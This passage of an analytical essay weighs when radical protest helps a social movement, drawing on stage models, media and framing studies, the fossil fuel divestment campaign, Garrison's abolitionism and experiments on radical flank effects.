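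Strickland measured lobbying, not protest, and studied only the voting stage, so the results fit the theory but don't test its comparison between stages. They also show how much the rules matter. In June 1982 the Illinois Senate voted 31 to 27 for the ERA, but the amendment failed because Illinois required a three-fifths majority.

Any finding that movements lose influence at the vote calls for caution. Suppose a strong movement can force a vote even in a hostile legislature, while a weak movement gets a vote only where legislators already agree with it. A comparison of the votes would then show strong movements doing no better than weak ones, even though the hostile legislatures voted only because of the strong movements. The effect of lobbying is hard to judge for a similar reason, since lobbyists concentrated on states where the result was in doubt.

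Movements can also have influence at late stages. McCammon, Campbell and colleagues found that suffragists won significant voting rights in 29 states before the Nineteenth Amendment guaranteed women the vote nationally, and that changing ideas about gender helped them. Moyer credits the Selma campaign of March 1965 with moving President Johnson and Congress to pass the Voting Rights Act by August. Selma is one case and can't overturn a comparison across states, but it suggests that the theory is better read as predicting less influence at late stages, rather than none.

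If pressure works best at getting a demand onto the agenda, a radical group has more opportunity to help before a bill exists than when legislators are about to vote on one. This implication is limited because none of these studies separated the effects of radical groups from those of moderates. A petition and a hunger strike may both count as pressure but not work equally well.

### Telling the three stages apart

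Each kind of stage has signs that an observer can check at the time:

- **Attention stage:** the number of news stories about the issue, the share of people who have heard of it, and its rank when pollsters ask about the country's most important problem.
- **Organizational stage:** how many groups have lasted several years, their paid staff, budgets and members, their registered lobbyists, and how often officials meet them.
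- **Policy stage:** whether anyone has introduced a bill, held a hearing or a vote, passed a law, funded it, and penalized someone for breaking it.

These signs of a movement's stage need interpretation. A bill without a strong chance of becoming law, like Wisconsin's early woman suffrage bills, shows that a demand has reached the legislature but not that it is advancing. A group with a large budget may still have no access to officials. A movement can also go backwards, as when its organizations close or a legislature repeals a law.

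The causes in this table are invented, but each combination could easily occur.

| Cause | Public attention | Moderate organizations | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferry safety, a month after a sinking | At its peak: the sinking leads the news | Early: there are none | Early: no bill |
| Lead in fishing weights | Early: few people have heard of the problem | Late: three charities meet the ministry every month | Middle: a bill has passed committee |
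| Secret blacklists of tenants | Rising | Late: a national federation has 40 staff | Early: nobody will sponsor a bill |
| Night flights | Late: coverage peaked six years ago | Early again: the main group has closed | Late: limits are law, but nobody enforces them |

The ferry campaign and the fishing-weights campaign are both "early", but in opposite senses. After the sinking, the public cares about ferry safety, but there are no moderates. A radical group would not need to attract attention, but the government would have no moderate group to negotiate with if it wanted to make an offer. The radicals might also become the only campaigners the public associates with ferry safety. With fishing weights, moderates exist, but the public doesn't care yet. A radical group could draw attention to the issue, but it could also cause the charities to lose their monthly meetings or frighten legislators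 away from the bill.

"Before moderates exist" and "before the public cares" are therefore different conditions, and evidence about one does not apply to the other. Moyer's stage two is a real example of the fishing-weights case. In the early 1970s, opponents of nuclear power were already arguing in licensing hearings and becoming experts, while most of the public supported reactors and knew little about their problems.

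### Stages written with hindsight

One objection to all stage models is that people construct them by working backwards from movements that succeeded. This is largely true of Moyer, whose subtitle refers to "successful social movements". He leaves out movements that spend thirty years in stage three and then disappear. Without such cases, nobody can say what proportion of movements with "ripening conditions" go on to take off, and the label itself implies that something is about to ripen. Moyer conceded that stage two might last indefinitely and that nobody expects a take-off beforehand. Both points make his plan much less useful for choosing when to act.

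Researchers can reduce the problem by including places where little happened. McCammon compared when suffragists in different states first organized, and noted that few studies had extensively compared circumstances where collective action occurs with those where it does not. The problem is smaller in the legislative studies than in Moyer's, because they include failed bills and the ERA campaign, which as a whole missed its deadline. But they still cover only movements strong enough to leave a legislative record.

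The objection is weaker against the three scales, as long as nobody uses them to forecast. They describe a cause's position on a given date, and they apply equally to causes that never succeed. The fishing-weights charities could meet the ministry every month for thirty years without getting anything, and they would still be at a late organizational stage the whole time.

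## The argument for radical action before moderates exist

People who want radicals to act early usually mean early on the organizational scale, before there is any group that officials would deal with. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. What a new cause lacks most is public attention.
2. Radical action is a good way to get it.
3. The action costs little, because no moderate group has a reputation to lose yet.
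4. The first group to define an issue widens the range of demands that people later treat as reasonable.
5. Attention brings recruits, and moderate groups follow.

If all five are true, radicals should go first and leave the negotiating to people who arrive later. William Lloyd Garrison, who began demanding the immediate abolition of American slavery in 1831, is the obvious example.

### Getting attention

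Attention is scarce, and Hilgartner and Bosk argued that a problem needs sustained drama to hold it, so one startling protest would probably not be enough. But a new cause also lacks staff, expertise and credibility, and these may be what brings attention in the first place.

Andrews and Caren (2010), in *Making the News*, surveyed 187 local environmental organizations in North Carolina and collected the 2,095 articles that mentioned them in 11 daily newspapers over the next two years. Groups with more staff got more coverage. Other things being equal, their estimates imply that groups with 400 to 3,199 members got nine or ten times as much coverage as groups with about 30 or fewer. Groups that took part in demonstrations got more than two and a half times as much as groups that did not. But each extra point on a five-point scale of confrontational strategy was associated with about 38 percent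 less coverage. A new radical group is likely to be small, confrontational, run by volunteers and devoted to a novel issue, all of which were associated with less coverage.

This weakens the second premise less than it seems to. The scale counted lawsuits and boycotts as confrontation, and under 6 percent of the groups reported anything like occupying a public space, too few to conclude much about such tactics. The groups also belonged to a long-established movement and dealt with local papers. Advocates of early radical action hope for the rare protest that makes national news, and two years of ordinary local coverage can't show how often that happens.

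Andrews and Caren review earlier research with mixed findings. In Madison, Wisconsin, newspapers were more likely to cover events involving conflict. In Washington, DC, the best predictors of coverage were a protest's size and where its issue stood in the media's attention cycle, which puts an unknown cause at a disadvantage.

The best evidence that a fringe can dominate coverage comes from *The Fringe Effect* (Bail, 2012), which used plagiarism-detection software to compare 1,084 press releases about Muslims, from 120 civil society organizations, with 50,407 newspaper articles and television transcripts from 2001 to 2008. After the September 11 attacks, most of the organizations put out pro-Muslim messages, but anti-Muslim fringe groups dominated the media with displays of fear and anger, and in time they changed mainstream discussion. A fringe can therefore shift a debate, but in this case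 the attacks had already made the subject major news, so the groups only had to compete over what the story meant.

### Being first to define the issue

Attention helps only if people take away roughly the message the radicals intended. Researchers interviewed by the Russell Sage Foundation said that not all coverage is useful, since activists also want reporters to convey how they define a problem and what they would do about it.

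Experiments have produced mixed results on whether the first definition of an issue lasts. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people an argument on one side of an issue and later an argument on the other. For example, some people first read that limiting urban sprawl would preserve open space, and then that it would raise housing costs. When days or weeks separated the two arguments, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded.

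Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, got the opposite result by letting people choose what to read between the first argument and a later one. In their experiment on health care reform, with 547 participants, those who could look for more information stuck to the first argument and rejected the later one, apparently because they looked for material that agreed with the first. Repeating the first argument several times had much the same effect.

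Being first therefore seems to help when people care enough to read more, or when somebody keeps repeating the first message. Neither is likely for an unknown cause, because few people will seek out more about it and a new group can't repeat its message often. Health care was also the subject of a fierce national debate at the time, so almost everyone in the experiment must already have heard of it.

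A more serious difficulty is that bad first impressions may last as long as good ones. If people first hear of a cause because its supporters blocked a bridge, and conclude that the supporters are cranks, they may keep that opinion. This also weakens the third premise. Before moderate groups exist, they have no reputation to lose, but the cause can get a bad name that they will inherit. Scientists or officials who had been thinking of speaking up may decide not to.

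Defenders of early action can reply that later groups will have different names, leaders and tactics, and that most of the public will have forgotten the bridge by then. That may well be right, but if people forget the bad impression, they will probably forget the bold demand too, and then the fourth premise fails.

### Having nobody to negotiate

As with the ferry campaign, a minister who wants to act after a successful protest may find no moderate group to propose a workable measure or accept a partial one. A new organization may need years to earn ministers' trust, and by then the public may have lost interest.

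Radicals may, however, create the moderates who later benefit. Some of their recruits will come to prefer lobbying, and others will quarrel with them and leave to start more respectable groups. *All the Movements Fit to Print* (Amenta et al., 2009) notes that organizations that get news coverage also tend to gain support. This is only a correlation, and the North Carolina figures suggest that it arises partly because large groups attract more coverage. Officials can also act without a moderate group if enough voters are worried, though they may then have only the affected industry to advise them on the measure.

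Whether radicals should take this gamble depends on how much they raise the chance that a moderate group forms and how much they lower that group's chance of winning anything, both of which are very hard to measure. In an invented example, an obscure cause without radicals has a 10 percent chance of producing a lasting moderate group within ten years, and such a group has a 40 percent chance of winning a concession, so the overall chance is 4 percent. If early radicals double the first figure to 20 percent, they have increased the overall chance of a concession even if they badly damage the group's reputation, as long as its chance of winning stays above 20 percent.

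Now suppose that moderates already had an 80 percent chance of forming, and that radicals raise it to 90. The overall chance of success was 32 percent without radicals, so they help only if the moderates' chance of winning once formed, originally 40 percent, stays above about 36. The case for early radicals is therefore much stronger for causes that moderates would otherwise be unlikely to take up, but those causes are hard to identify in advance.

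Early protest also warns opponents. Companies that profit from the existing arrangement may already have lawyers, lobbyists and press officers, so they can respond at once and pay for the repetition that helps a first message stick. In American climate politics, *Where Ideology Meets Private Interest* (2024) examines a network of organizations that oppose climate action, many of them with foundation money. Radicals can answer that such opponents would organize anyway once anyone proposed a serious measure, and that a public fight gives reporters the conflict they like. The climate example can't settle whether opponents would have organized anyway, since climate change was already a famous cause. The evidence doesn't support even a guess, but the radicals' first claim is more plausible for an industry that watches for threats because it faces large losses than for one that might not have noticed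 a small rule change.

A lone radical group also can't make anyone else look reasonable by comparison. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) found a contrast effect, but in experiments that included a moderate group. One reply is that the contrast may come later, when moderates appear, or may benefit individuals in the meantime. For example, a legislator who proposes an inquiry looks cautious next to people who demand a ban. This is plausible but largely untested. In 2023, Grandy and Hiatt wrote that no study had both theorized and tested what makes a radical flank effect positive or negative.

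### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

The campaign for fossil fuel divestment is some evidence that a radical demand can open up a debate. In 2012 the American writer Bill McKibben and 350.org, the climate group he founded, began pressing universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", while other campaigners wanted limits on carbon across the economy and avoided demonizing any one industry. *The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) reports that 749 institutions with about $5.53 trillion in investments were taking part by September 2017.

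That year Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman published a study of whether the campaign had changed the climate debate. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they analyzed about 42,000 articles published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015. They used text-analysis software to map the people, organizations and issues in these articles as a network, and scored each one by how central it was. Roughly, an issue scores high if it has strong links to other high-scoring issues.

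Until mid-2012, liberal issues such as a carbon tax were about as central to the network as conservative ones, which mostly involved denying climate change. Divestment was on the network's edge. Over the next year, divestment and the liberal issues rose together and came to dominate the network. They slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015 but otherwise stayed well above their old level. The liberal issues' centrality scores rose by 97 percent on average, and the carbon tax's by 134 percent.

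In The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, Schifeling and Hoffman say that investors, insurers and even the governor of the Bank of England took up a version of McKibben's message in financial language, talking about "stranded assets" such as fuel reserves that companies might never be able to use. Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a 2014 book that attacked capitalism itself, had far less effect on the debate. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that it was too far from mainstream views for anyone to translate in this way. That could be right, but a book and a campaign on hundreds of campuses differ in many other ways.

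The scores measure prominence, not agreement, so an article attacking a carbon tax could presumably raise the tax's score. The study also can't show what would have happened without McKibben. Hurricane Sandy hit New York in October 2012, around the time the scores began to climb, and severe weather was one of the issues that moved toward the center. Roberts adds that the data stop before the 2016 election and that the American debate was unusual because one of the two main parties rejected the problem altogether.

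The campaign may have had a larger financial effect than Schifeling and Hoffman thought. They saw little effect on the share prices of the big fossil fuel companies, but Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) found that divestment pledges that went viral lowered the share prices of high-carbon companies generally.

The case is an imperfect test of the early argument, though, because moderate climate groups were well established by 2012. Policy Options' *How Bill McKibben changed environmental politics and took on the oil patch* (2013) traces McKibben's path from writer to movement leader back to 1989. In the 1970s Russell Train, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, had thanked God for David Brower, the combative former head of the Sierra Club: "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." In 2009 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap carbon emissions. When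 divestment drew attention to a carbon tax, economists, lobbyists and legislators were ready to argue for one.

Even the idea of stranded assets had a respectable source. BusinessGreen's *Investors' new climate calculation* refers to a 2011 analysis by Carbon Tracker, a small financial research group, that described the concept a year before McKibben's campaign began. The campaign was also radical mainly in its demand. Its students were asking universities to sell shares, so it is weak evidence about more disruptive tactics.

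### The same blockade for two causes

Suppose a common floor sealant gives off a vapor that slowly harms children, and almost nobody knows. Thirty people sit in the doorway of the education ministry until the police carry them away, and the evening news covers the protest for two minutes.

In one version of the story, nobody else is working on the problem. A reporter who wants a second opinion calls the manufacturer. A parent who looks up the sealant finds photographs of the arrests and the manufacturer's assurances that it is safe. A junior minister wants to act but has no proposal to consider and nobody to meet except the people who blocked the door. Two of the protesters may later found a respectable charity, but news coverage will have ended by then.

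In the other version, two chemists and a retired head teacher run a tiny institute. They have published measurements from forty schools and a two-page draft rule. The blockade and the news report are the same, but the reporter has someone else to call and the parent finds the measurements. The minister can meet the chemists while refusing to meet the protesters, and a worried donor can give money to the institute.

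The manufacturer learns of the campaign on the same day in both versions, and the protesters look just as unreasonable to anyone trying to get through the door. But if the institute already exists, the attention can lead to a meeting that week, and the protesters can make the institute look moderate by comparison.

The blockade could also hurt the institute. The manufacturer will probably claim that the chemists were behind it, and some schools may stop letting them in. An institute with forty schools and no regular access to the ministry can probably withstand that. If a single school authority had supplied all its data, the institute might not survive.

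## Garrison and immediate abolition, 1831 to 1860

William Lloyd Garrison published the first issue of *The Liberator*, his antislavery newspaper, in Boston on January 1, 1831. Americans had been organizing against slavery since the Revolution, as Sean Wilentz argues in The New York Review of Books, reviewing Paul Polgar's history of the earlier abolitionists. That history counts against treating Garrison as nearly a pure example of a radical who acted before moderates existed, though his colleague Wendell Phillips later called him "the first man to begin a movement designed to annihilate slavery".

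### What "immediate" meant

Garrison was an immediatist. Immediatists held that slavery was a sin and that slaveholders should therefore end it at once. They opposed compensating the owners, who in their view had never had a right to own anyone, and they expected freed people to stay in the United States.

Abolitionists meant different things by "immediate" abolition. Garrison wanted an instant end to racial discrimination as well as to slavery. According to Wilentz, his rivals within the movement proposed an urgent but more gradual emancipation within the limits of the Constitution, which most abolitionists thought barred the federal government from ending slavery in states that already had it.

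Supporters of gradual emancipation wanted laws that would end slavery over a generation or more. Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 1780. It freed the children of enslaved mothers, but only after up to 28 years of service. A girl born in 1781 might have to serve until 1809, while her mother stayed enslaved for life unless her owner freed her.

Colonizationists wanted to send free Black Americans abroad. Henry Clay, Andrew Jackson and others founded the American Colonization Society in 1816. It attracted some people who hoped to speed the end of slavery and others who mainly wanted to be rid of free Black neighbors.

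### The abolitionists before Garrison

The Pennsylvania Abolition Society, which dates from 1775, and New York's manumission society, founded in 1785, were moderate by almost any definition. They recruited eminent men such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Hamilton, discouraged displays of passion and admitted only white members. The New York society even admitted slaveholders. Between 1784 and 1801 the two societies' lawyers won freedom for at least 300 people. The New Yorkers also helped secure a gradual emancipation law in 1799 and an 1817 law that, in 1827, freed everyone still enslaved in the state. But the societies were small. Only about 1,200 people joined the Pennsylvania society before 1840.

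By 1830 the older antislavery groups were in trouble. The spread of cotton plantations had made slaveholders more powerful. From 1819 to 1821 Congress fought over whether to admit Missouri as a slave state, and the fight frightened national politicians into rebuilding the party system to keep slavery out of debate. The Colonization Society had overtaken the older groups, and people generally associated antislavery opinion with colonization.

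Many Black Americans had rejected colonization well before Garrison did. There were fifty Black antislavery societies by 1830, according to an EBSCO research guide. In 1829 David Walker, a Black clothes dealer in Boston, published an *Appeal* that denounced colonization and defended the right of enslaved people to resist by force. Officials in several southern states tried to suppress the pamphlet. Garrison briefly favored a version of colonization, until James Forten, a Black leader in Philadelphia, and Black activists in Boston persuaded him that it served slaveholders and that gradualism was useless and immoral.

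### From one newspaper to two thousand societies

*The Liberator* had a circulation of only about 3,000, so Garrison needed an organization to reach more people. In January 1832 he and a dozen others founded the New England Anti-Slavery Society at the African Meeting House in Boston. In December 1833 he presided as reformers from ten states created the American Anti-Slavery Society. CCCOnline's *4.6 Antislavery and Abolitionism* notes that the founders based their case for immediate emancipation on the Declaration of Independence and "the truths of Divine Revelation". Arthur and Lewis Tappan, wealthy New York merchants, provided much of the money, and Theodore Dwight Weld built a network of converts in the Midwest.

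The Society grew quickly. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) reports more than 400 chapters in 1835, 1,350 in 1838 and over 2,000 in 1840. Teresa Goddu's *Selling Antislavery* (2020) cites an abolitionist newspaper's 1837 estimate that about one new society was forming each day, which roughly fits those totals.

The membership figures are less reliable. The Society's state-by-state report for 1838 adds up to about 73,000 members, which Jenkins and Stewart think is too low. The usual figure for 1840 is 200,000. If both figures were right, the average chapter would have grown from 54 members to nearly 100 in two years. Even the lower figure is about sixty times the number of people who had ever joined the Pennsylvania society.

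New York, Massachusetts and Ohio had almost two thirds of the antislavery chapters in 1838. Maryland, Virginia and the states farther south had none. Virginia had an abolition society in 1793, so organized opposition to slavery had since grown greatly in the North while shrinking in the South.

Garrison and the Tappans were also lucky in their timing, because an equally eloquent editor in 1790 would have had fewer ways to reach sympathetic readers. In *Antislavery in America*, King and Haveman (2008) studied the founding of antislavery societies between 1790 and 1840 and concluded that the growth of magazines caused societies to form. They also found that churches that stressed improving this world helped organizing, while churches focused mainly on the afterlife hindered it.

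### Mail, mobs and the gag rule

In the summer of 1835 the Society mailed antislavery literature to white southerners, hoping to appeal to their consciences. The campaign failed to persuade slaveholders, and southern leaders treated it as a call for slave revolt. Postmasters seized and destroyed the mail under the guidance of the postmaster general, and several communities offered $50,000 for Arthur Tappan, dead or alive.

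Many northerners were hostile too. On October 21, 1835, one mob broke up the founding meeting of New York's state antislavery society in Utica, and another dragged Garrison through the streets of Boston. Gerrit Smith, a rich landowner who had supported colonization, invited the Utica delegates to finish their meeting at his home and became one of the movement's main donors. The Claremont Review of Books recounts that in 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, attacked the warehouse holding antislavery editor Elijah Lovejoy's printing press and killed him in a gunfight.

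After the mail campaign the Society turned to Congress, where it asked for much less than immediate abolition everywhere. Its main request was an end to slavery in the District of Columbia, where the Constitution gave Congress explicit power to legislate. Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, collected the 8,647 surviving petitions about slavery that Americans sent to the House of Representatives between 1833 and 1845. The petitions averaged 100 signatures each, and about 34 percent concerned the District, 31 percent Texas and 12 percent the western territories. So although the Society's goal was radical, much of its work was the kind that moderates usually do.

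On May 26, 1836, the House voted 117 to 68 for the gag rule, which set aside every petition about slavery without printing it or acting on it. The rule's sponsors said they wanted to restore tranquility, but petitioning increased sharply. Of the surviving petitions, 159 date from the two Congresses that sat from 1833 to 1837, and 5,437 date from the Congress of 1837 to 1839.

The early records seem to be incomplete, which exaggerates the contrast. A House committee hostile to the petitioners counted 176 petitions in the 1835–36 session alone, and Massachusetts abolitionists counted at least 500. But even 500 is less than a tenth of the later number. (The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* gives a far higher total, more than 130,000 petitions about the District in 1837–38. That may be a count of signatures.)

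The gag rule was one of several reasons for the increase. Texas had asked to join the Union, and Angelina and Sarah Grimké, sisters from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, were touring the North and urging women to collect signatures. But the rule gave women a particular grievance, because petitioning was one of the few ways they could take part in politics. Carpenter and Moore found that women who canvassed other women gathered at least 50 percent more signatures than men with the same requests in the same places.

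Most white northerners cared little about enslaved people, but they did care about their own right to petition. The gag rule let abolitionists argue that slavery threatened white people's liberties as well. Jenkins and Stewart traced how members of the House voted on the rule until its repeal:

| Date | Result | Northern Democrats for the gag | Southern Democrats for the gag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
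| May 1836 | Adopted, 117–68 | 82% | 81% |
| December 1838 | Renewed, 126–78 | 81% | 96% |
| January 1840 | Made a standing rule, 114–108 | 51% | 100% |
| December 1844 | Repealed, 108–80 | 35% | 100% |

Part of the drop in 1840 came from a change in the rule's wording. Earlier versions let members present petitions before the House set them aside, while under the new rule the House refused to receive them at all.

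Elections probably explain much of the later drop. Abolitionists founded the Liberty Party in 1840, and in 1842–43 it ran in 120 House races. It rarely got more than 5 percent of the vote, but in 15 northern races it got more votes than the margin between the two main candidates. Newly elected northern Democrats represented districts with slightly more antislavery societies and Liberty voters than the districts of veteran northern Democrats. In 1844 the newcomers supported repeal by 51 to 21, while the veterans opposed it by 8 to 4. The differences between districts were small, and too few members changed their votes for a reliable statistical test. Still, the repeal is the clearest case in this period of Congress conceding something abolitionists wanted, although it only restored a procedure and did not free anyone.

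### The split of 1840 and the antislavery parties

The American Anti-Slavery Society split in May 1840, after its members put a woman, Abby Kelley, on its business committee. The Tappans and their allies left and formed a rival society. They wanted to concentrate on slavery, and also objected to the number of other causes Garrison had taken up. He supported women's rights, attacked the clergy and condemned electoral politics as corrupting. James Birney, one of the Society's leaders, ran for president that year as the Liberty Party's first candidate.

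Later parties asked for less and won more votes. The Free Soil Party, founded in 1848, opposed slavery in the western territories but did not propose to abolish it in the South. Its first presidential candidate, Martin Van Buren, had supported the gag rule twelve years earlier. He won about 10 percent of the vote. The Republican Party, founded in 1854, also promised to stop slavery from spreading, and its candidate, Abraham Lincoln, won the presidency in 1860 with about 40 percent of the vote. Garrison, meanwhile, had become more radical, and in 1854 he publicly burned a copy of the Constitution.

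### Whether Garrison was an early flank

Garrison was late relative to one generation of moderates and early relative to the next. The gradualist societies already existed when he started *The Liberator*, and Pennsylvania's was more than fifty years old. But they were declining and had never been able to contest a national election. Antislavery parties that could do so appeared 9 to 23 years later.

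The older generation seems to have gained nothing from Garrison. Most of its societies disappeared by the end of the 1830s or soon after, as immediatists took over the cause. This looks like a negative flank effect, although the societies were already losing ground to the Colonization Society before 1831.

The later generation gained experienced abolitionists. Birney had helped to lead the Society before he ran for office, and Smith, whom the Utica mob had pushed toward the immediatists, helped to found the Liberty Party. Their careers support one premise of the general argument for early radicals, that they attract recruits who later form moderate groups.

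It is harder to show that the parties gained by comparison with Garrison. White southerners did not find the Republicans reassuringly moderate, since seven states seceded before Lincoln took office. In the North, Republicans worked hard to deny that they were abolitionists, which suggests that the association lost them votes. Some northern voters may still have found a ban on slavery in the territories more acceptable because Garrison demanded much more, but this is a guess, since nobody polled them.

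Garrison was not early in terms of public attention either, because the Missouri crisis had made slavery a leading national issue a decade before. Party leaders had then worked to suppress the issue.

### The historians' dispute

For decades even historians who admired the abolitionists tried to protect the movement's reputation by playing down Garrison's part in it. Dwight Dumond called him "insufferably arrogant", a judgment that a review of Aileen Kraditor's more favorable account in The New York Review of Books quotes as typical. Historians still disagree about whether he helped, and about whether he mattered much at all. Each of the main explanations implies something about the order of events:

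| Explanation | Expected order of events |
| --- | --- |
| Garrison opened the debate | Little organized opposition before 1831, fast growth soon after, then parties led by people he had drawn in |
| Garrison provoked a damaging backlash | Southern leaders tolerate debate until 1831 and suppress it afterwards |
| Black activists led the way | Black opposition to colonization and gradualism comes before white immediatism |
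| Political abolitionists mattered most | Votes in Congress change after abolitionists start running candidates |
| Territorial expansion mattered most | Conflict flares up when the country adds or organizes territory, whatever abolitionists are doing |

The northern emancipation laws and the Missouri crisis came before 1831, which weakens the claim that Garrison opened the debate over slavery. The growth of abolitionism in the 1830s does fit that claim, and the National Endowment for the Humanities' *The Agitator* credits his passion with drawing several later leaders to the cause, before his increasing radicalism alienated them. Wilentz credits him more narrowly with arguing more forcefully than anyone else that abolitionists should replace gradualism with a militant campaign. That seems about right, since the older societies had neither the numbers nor the methods of the new one.

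The essay *Moral Minority* (1998) makes the case that Garrison did harm. It argues that abolitionists angered white southerners by condemning slaveholders as harshly as slavery, and so helped to bring on an ideological cold war between North and South. Southern repression certainly grew in 1835 in direct response to the Society's mail, but it began before Garrison. A South Carolina planter was warning of a "momentous crisis" brought on by northern fanatics in 1825, and southern officials tried to suppress Walker's *Appeal* before *The Liberator* existed. Nat Turner's slave rebellion in Virginia in August 1831 further alarmed slaveholders, and nobody can now separate its effect from that of *The Liberator*, founded eight months earlier.

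The backlash ended whatever chance abolitionists had of persuading slaveholders, but it helped them in the North, where their societies multiplied during the years of mobs and gag rules. Another essay in The New York Review of Books argues that southern attacks on free speech and the right of petition had nearly exhausted northern patience by 1860, even though most northerners still did not want immediate emancipation. Someone who thinks slaveholders might have agreed to gradual abolition will therefore judge Garrison much more harshly than someone who thinks only northern votes could have threatened slavery. The growth of the cotton economy makes such an agreement seem unlikely.

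The order of events strongly supports the claim that Black activists led the way. Walker, Forten and dozens of Black societies came before Garrison, who learned directly from Black activists. Cameron goes further in *To Plead Our Own Cause* and argues that Black activists in Massachusetts began organized abolitionism in America. Black activists' earlier start does not explain why white northerners first joined in large numbers in the 1830s.

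Soni, Klein and Eisenstein (2021), in *Abolitionist Networks*, looked for influence in the language of ten newspapers and magazines, using about 90,000 articles from 1827 to 1865. Their software represents the meaning of a word by the words that tend to appear near it. When a word's meaning changed, they calculated how far one paper, A, was ahead of another, B:

lead of A over B = (match between A's earlier use and B's later use) ÷ (match between B's earlier use and B's later use)

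If the two matches are 0.6 and 0.4, the lead score is 1.5, which means A was already using the word much as B later would. A score of 1 means neither paper led. To rule out chance, they shuffled words between papers 100 times and kept only the 435 leads that beat 95 percent of the shuffled results.

*The Liberator* ranked highest as a leader. The most common pairing was *The Liberator* leading the *National Anti-Slavery Standard*, on 32 words. Abolitionists had started the *Standard* in 1840 as a more moderate alternative, so this is what one would expect if moderates were picking up a radical's language. But *The Colored American*, a Black newspaper, led *The Liberator* on "immediate" and "fight", and Soni and colleagues take this as a sign that *The Colored American*'s editors deserve more of the credit for the movement's urgency.

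Neither result is strong evidence in the dispute over Garrison. *The Colored American* began in 1837, six years after *The Liberator*, so it can't show who introduced immediatism. *Freedom's Journal*, a Black newspaper founded in 1827, closed too early for the comparison. In the second most common pairing, *Godey's Lady's Book*, a women's magazine that was rarely political, led the *Standard*. Some of the strongest leads were on words like "growing" and "hoped". The method probably picks up changes in prose style as well as political influence.

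Wilentz thinks Garrison mattered less than his rivals, who went into electoral politics. They had the larger following, and their campaigns led to the Republican Party. The votes on the gag rule only partly fit this view. Northern Democrats' support for the rule fell from 81 to 51 percent by January 1840, before the Liberty Party had run any candidates. Their support fell further after 1842, which fits his view better.

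Territorial expansion explains the timing of the big conflicts better than abolitionist activity does. The fight over Missouri came before Garrison's campaign, and nearly a third of the surviving petitions were about Texas. The Free Soil Party formed months after the United States took a vast area from Mexico, and the Republican Party formed in response to an 1854 law that opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery.

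The Missouri crisis led to a compromise and a party system designed to avoid the subject of slavery, while the crisis of 1854 produced a major antislavery party within months. Expansion does not explain why the outcomes were so different. One difference is that by 1854 many thousands of Northerners had run antislavery societies, collected signatures or campaigned for a third party, and almost none of them had been doing so in 1820. Garrison helped start this organizing, along with the Black activists who converted him and the Tappans, who paid for much of it. With only one country to look at, it is impossible to say whether a party like the Republicans would have formed without them.

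## The argument for radical action once moderates can negotiate

Garrison at first had no antislavery party that could turn pressure into votes in Congress. The argument for later radical action is that once moderates have staff, a worked-out proposal and regular meetings with officials, they can secure the concessions that radicals make the government willing to give. The radicals then only have to improve the moderates' position. They might do this by making the moderates look reasonable to the public (contrast) or by making officials want a deal with the moderates (bargaining).

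### Contrast

A person might hear on the same evening that one climate group has blocked a motorway and another has handed in a petition. The blockade changes the person's idea of how far climate campaigners will go, so the petition seems mild. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, and they identify more easily with a group that looks reasonable. That makes them more willing to sign, donate or turn up. This affects officials only if the larger following makes the moderates harder to ignore.

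Waging Nonviolence (2022) gives Friends of the Earth and 350.org as examples of groups that could gain in this way from Just Stop Oil. Just Stop Oil was a small British group that disrupted traffic, sports events and museums from 2022 to 2025, demanding that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects.

The same evening's news could also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call assimilation. The person may decide that climate campaigners in general are a menace, and trust the petitioners less. Contrast therefore occurs only if people have heard of the moderate group and can tell it apart from the radicals.

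In interviews that Waging Nonviolence (2023) describes, some Just Stop Oil supporters used the idea of a radical flank to explain their protests at oil terminals, but they saw their own demand, rather than a separate organization, as the moderate counterpart. One said the idea was for people to hate the messenger, presumably while accepting the message. That might change public opinion without any moderate organization, but somebody would still have to negotiate the policy.

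### Bargaining

Bargaining can work even if nobody likes the moderates any better. It goes roughly like this:

1. Radicals impose a cost on an official, or make one seem likely.
2. The official decides that ignoring the movement will cost more than giving something up.
3. The official prefers to deal with the moderates, because they ask for less or because meeting them looks less like surrender.
4. The moderates accept an offer and persuade enough of their own members to live with it.
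5. The disruption shrinks, because the radicals lose recruits, sympathy or a reason to continue.

Like contrast, this requires a visible moderate group that the official believes is separate from the radicals. The official must also be able to concede, and the moderates must be able to accept. A transport minister can't grant a carbon tax that only the finance ministry controls, and a moderate leader can't accept a smaller tax than the group demanded if its members would revolt.

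The fifth step seems the weakest. If the groups are separate, as Freeman thought they must be, the moderates can't promise that the blockades will stop, and an official who expects them to continue has little reason to make a deal. If the moderates do control the radicals, the official can blame the moderates for the blockades. Bargaining probably works best between these extremes, where a concession to the moderates draws support away from the radicals without anyone ordering them to stop.

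Activists believe in this mechanism. One Black Lives Matter activist interviewed for *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention* said that "a protest only works with the threat of a riot", and many interviewees described Malcolm X and Martin Luther King as complementary. These interviews can't show how officials decide. Neither can the Ford Foundation's records, which concern a donor that wasn't facing a riot it could end by making a grant. The British suffragettes are a more direct test, because ministers could have negotiated with moderate suffragists.

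### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested contrast much more than bargaining, because they can measure contrast by asking members of the public to read about two groups. Simpson and colleagues did this in two experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Everyone read about one group and then about a second, which was always the same moderate group. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group's tactics were moderate or radical, and whether its demands were.

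In the climate experiment, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical one was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones involved property damage and violence.

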